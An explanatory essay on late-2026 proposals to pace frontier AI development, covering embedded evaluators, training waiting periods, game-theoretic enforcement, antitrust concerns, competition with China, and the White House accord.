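*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Labs would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would pace frontier development more generally. The government could block risky training. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

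Such a wait would matter more as research became faster. If a new generation of models took six months to build, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months at most, reducing the number of generations in three years from six to four. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would reduce the number from 36 to nine. However quickly a model could build its successor, the wait would limit the lab to about four generations a year.

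Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators since September and had taken other first steps toward following the framework voluntarily, and that it hoped to formalize these steps over time. The evaluators make it easier to see whether Anthropic is keeping its promises but do not by themselves slow it down, so its clearest unilateral commitment was to the part of the plan that sets it back least in the race.

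He still thought a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also described how hiring can drive a race to the top. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, hiring can spread caution as well as ambition. But it should work best for practices that recruits can see and that rivals can copy without much sacrifice, and a large delay in training doesn't meet either condition.

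OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. Altman and Brockman wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI had made superintelligence its aim less than two years earlier, and this made that aim conditional, at least on paper.

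They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The measure is precise and easy to compute, but it may miss much of what makes a model dangerous. A lab could probably keep perplexity steady while making a model far more capable by training it to reason for longer or to use tools. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

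### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei, Altman and the petition's signers all argued that labs have to slow down together. The standard explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pace their work or race. The table shows one lab's payoffs, in invented numbers, and the other lab faces the same choice.

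| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 4 | 2 |

A lab that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival paces, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice either way, like carelessness in Askell and colleagues' model, and each lab ends up with 2, though each would have had 3 if both had paced. A promise to pace doesn't help, because a lab that expects its rival to keep the promise still does better by racing.

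Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 6 on a lab that races, and inspectors catch such a lab with probability *q*. The expected penalty, 6*q*, is subtracted from the bottom row of the table.

- At *q* = 10%, the penalty averages 0.6, and racing is still better whatever the rival does.
- At *q* = 25%, it averages 1.5. The lab should now pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pace.
- At *q* = 50%, it averages 3, and pacing is better whatever the rival does.

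Weak enforcement therefore leaves the dilemma in place, moderate enforcement turns it into a problem of trust, and strong enforcement makes trust unnecessary. A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection, but a law without inspectors or without penalties leaves the payoffs in the original table unchanged.

Inspection can still help without a legal penalty if the labs deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs in the table are monthly, and that a lab would start racing once it discovered its rival was secretly doing so. Over a year, a lab that cheats and is discovered after one month gains 1 that month, then loses 1 in each of the other 11. If discovery takes nine months, it gains 9 and loses only 3. Quick detection therefore makes cheating a net loss, and evaluators inside the labs could provide it because they would see training runs that rivals cannot.

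That reasoning fails if a few months of secret racing would be enough to win permanently, because the rival's threat to start racing again would come too late. People who believe the winner takes all should therefore want stricter inspection than people who expect followers to catch up.

Some officials have proposed rules that would change companies' incentives. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI. In Congress, a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*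 (December 2026). Lawmakers also have to consider the economic cost of a slowdown. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI.

### Who benefits from pacing?

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but does not trust him to design the rules. He argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the AI race at the time, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf suggests that Amodei would delay taking Anthropic public if he were worried enough, but the company went ahead two months later.

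Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. If they earned far less than the engineers beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, but the money to match the engineers' salaries would probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, is neither independent nor large enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

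Amodei has partly answered this. In September he asked governments to require other labs to accept evaluators, and in November he proposed making that requirement law. An evaluator with legal authority would be much harder to dismiss. But a legal mandate alone does not settle who chooses or pays the evaluators. The law required Enron to have its accounts audited, but Enron still chose and paid Andersen.

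Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory audits and evaluators would favor Anthropic, because it already has them and a smaller competitor would have to start paying for them. A waiting period after a large jump in capability would mostly restrain the leading lab, which might well be Anthropic. A permanent cap on capability could protect the leaders' products from better ones.

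The labs' lobbying would be a useful check on their sincerity. After Pachocki's essay, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. A lab that supports a binding speed limit while it is ahead gives up an advantage it could otherwise keep, so its support is more credible than an essay.

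### When coordination looks like collusion

Even labs that trust one another may not be legally free to agree to step back. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, though each may decide to do so independently. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

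On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

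The subscribers face much the same problem as anyone trying to explain how the AGI goal spread. Several companies said similar things within a few days, which could reflect an agreement, imitation or a shared reaction to the same events, and only an agreement would be illegal. The talks Lehane described give the subscribers evidence beyond public statements, but companies can discuss how to test models without agreeing to delay them. The defendants also released new models that autumn, which makes an effective agreement to slow down less plausible.

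The suit may still discourage coordination, whatever its merits. Labs can share safety research at fairly low legal risk, but a private promise to delay training is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. OpenAI's charter clause would face the same problem because it is a promise to stop competing. A law that imposed the same delay on every lab would avoid the problem, since the labs wouldn't have to make a deal with each other. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

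### "The Chinese won't pause"

US law could bind American labs but not Chinese ones. On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, Bessent assumes that the rival will race whatever the United States does. That makes racing the better choice, with a payoff of 2 instead of 0. This is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but Anthropic, OpenAI and the petition's signers were asking for a slowdown that included other countries. Whether China would join one depends partly on what it was offered and whether each side could check on the other.

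The argument also depends on how close China is. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and China has much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and slows to two-thirds of its current speed, while China does not slow. The lead would shrink by four months a year and last for two years. It could last longer if Chinese labs rely on copying American advances, because there would be fewer to copy.

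Amodei accepts much of Bessent's concern. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep US export controls on chips while seeking safety agreements with China. Unlike Bessent, he thinks the US should use part of its lead to improve safety.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum more completely reject the case for racing. They argue that a race would greatly increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, so they think winning is worth less than supporters of racing assume. They recommend international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, and expect this approach to bring most of the promised benefits with much less danger.

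Their strongest reply to Bessent is that losing control of AI would also make "nothing else matter", whichever country built it. They have little evidence so far that China would keep an agreement. In September the US and Chinese governments took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). A hotline could help the two countries build trust, but it would not limit how fast either develops AI.

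### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

On December 3 the White House said that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline for minimum standards for internal controls is a month later, on January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

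The accord could make it easier to detect a lab that breaks its promises, and its list of companies is broader than the group that endorsed Amodei's essay. But the companies are hiring the auditors themselves, an arrangement Karpf warned about, and the commitments are voluntary. The December announcement also set no limit on the speed of AI development, so a company could pass an audit of its internal controls while training its next model as fast as possible.
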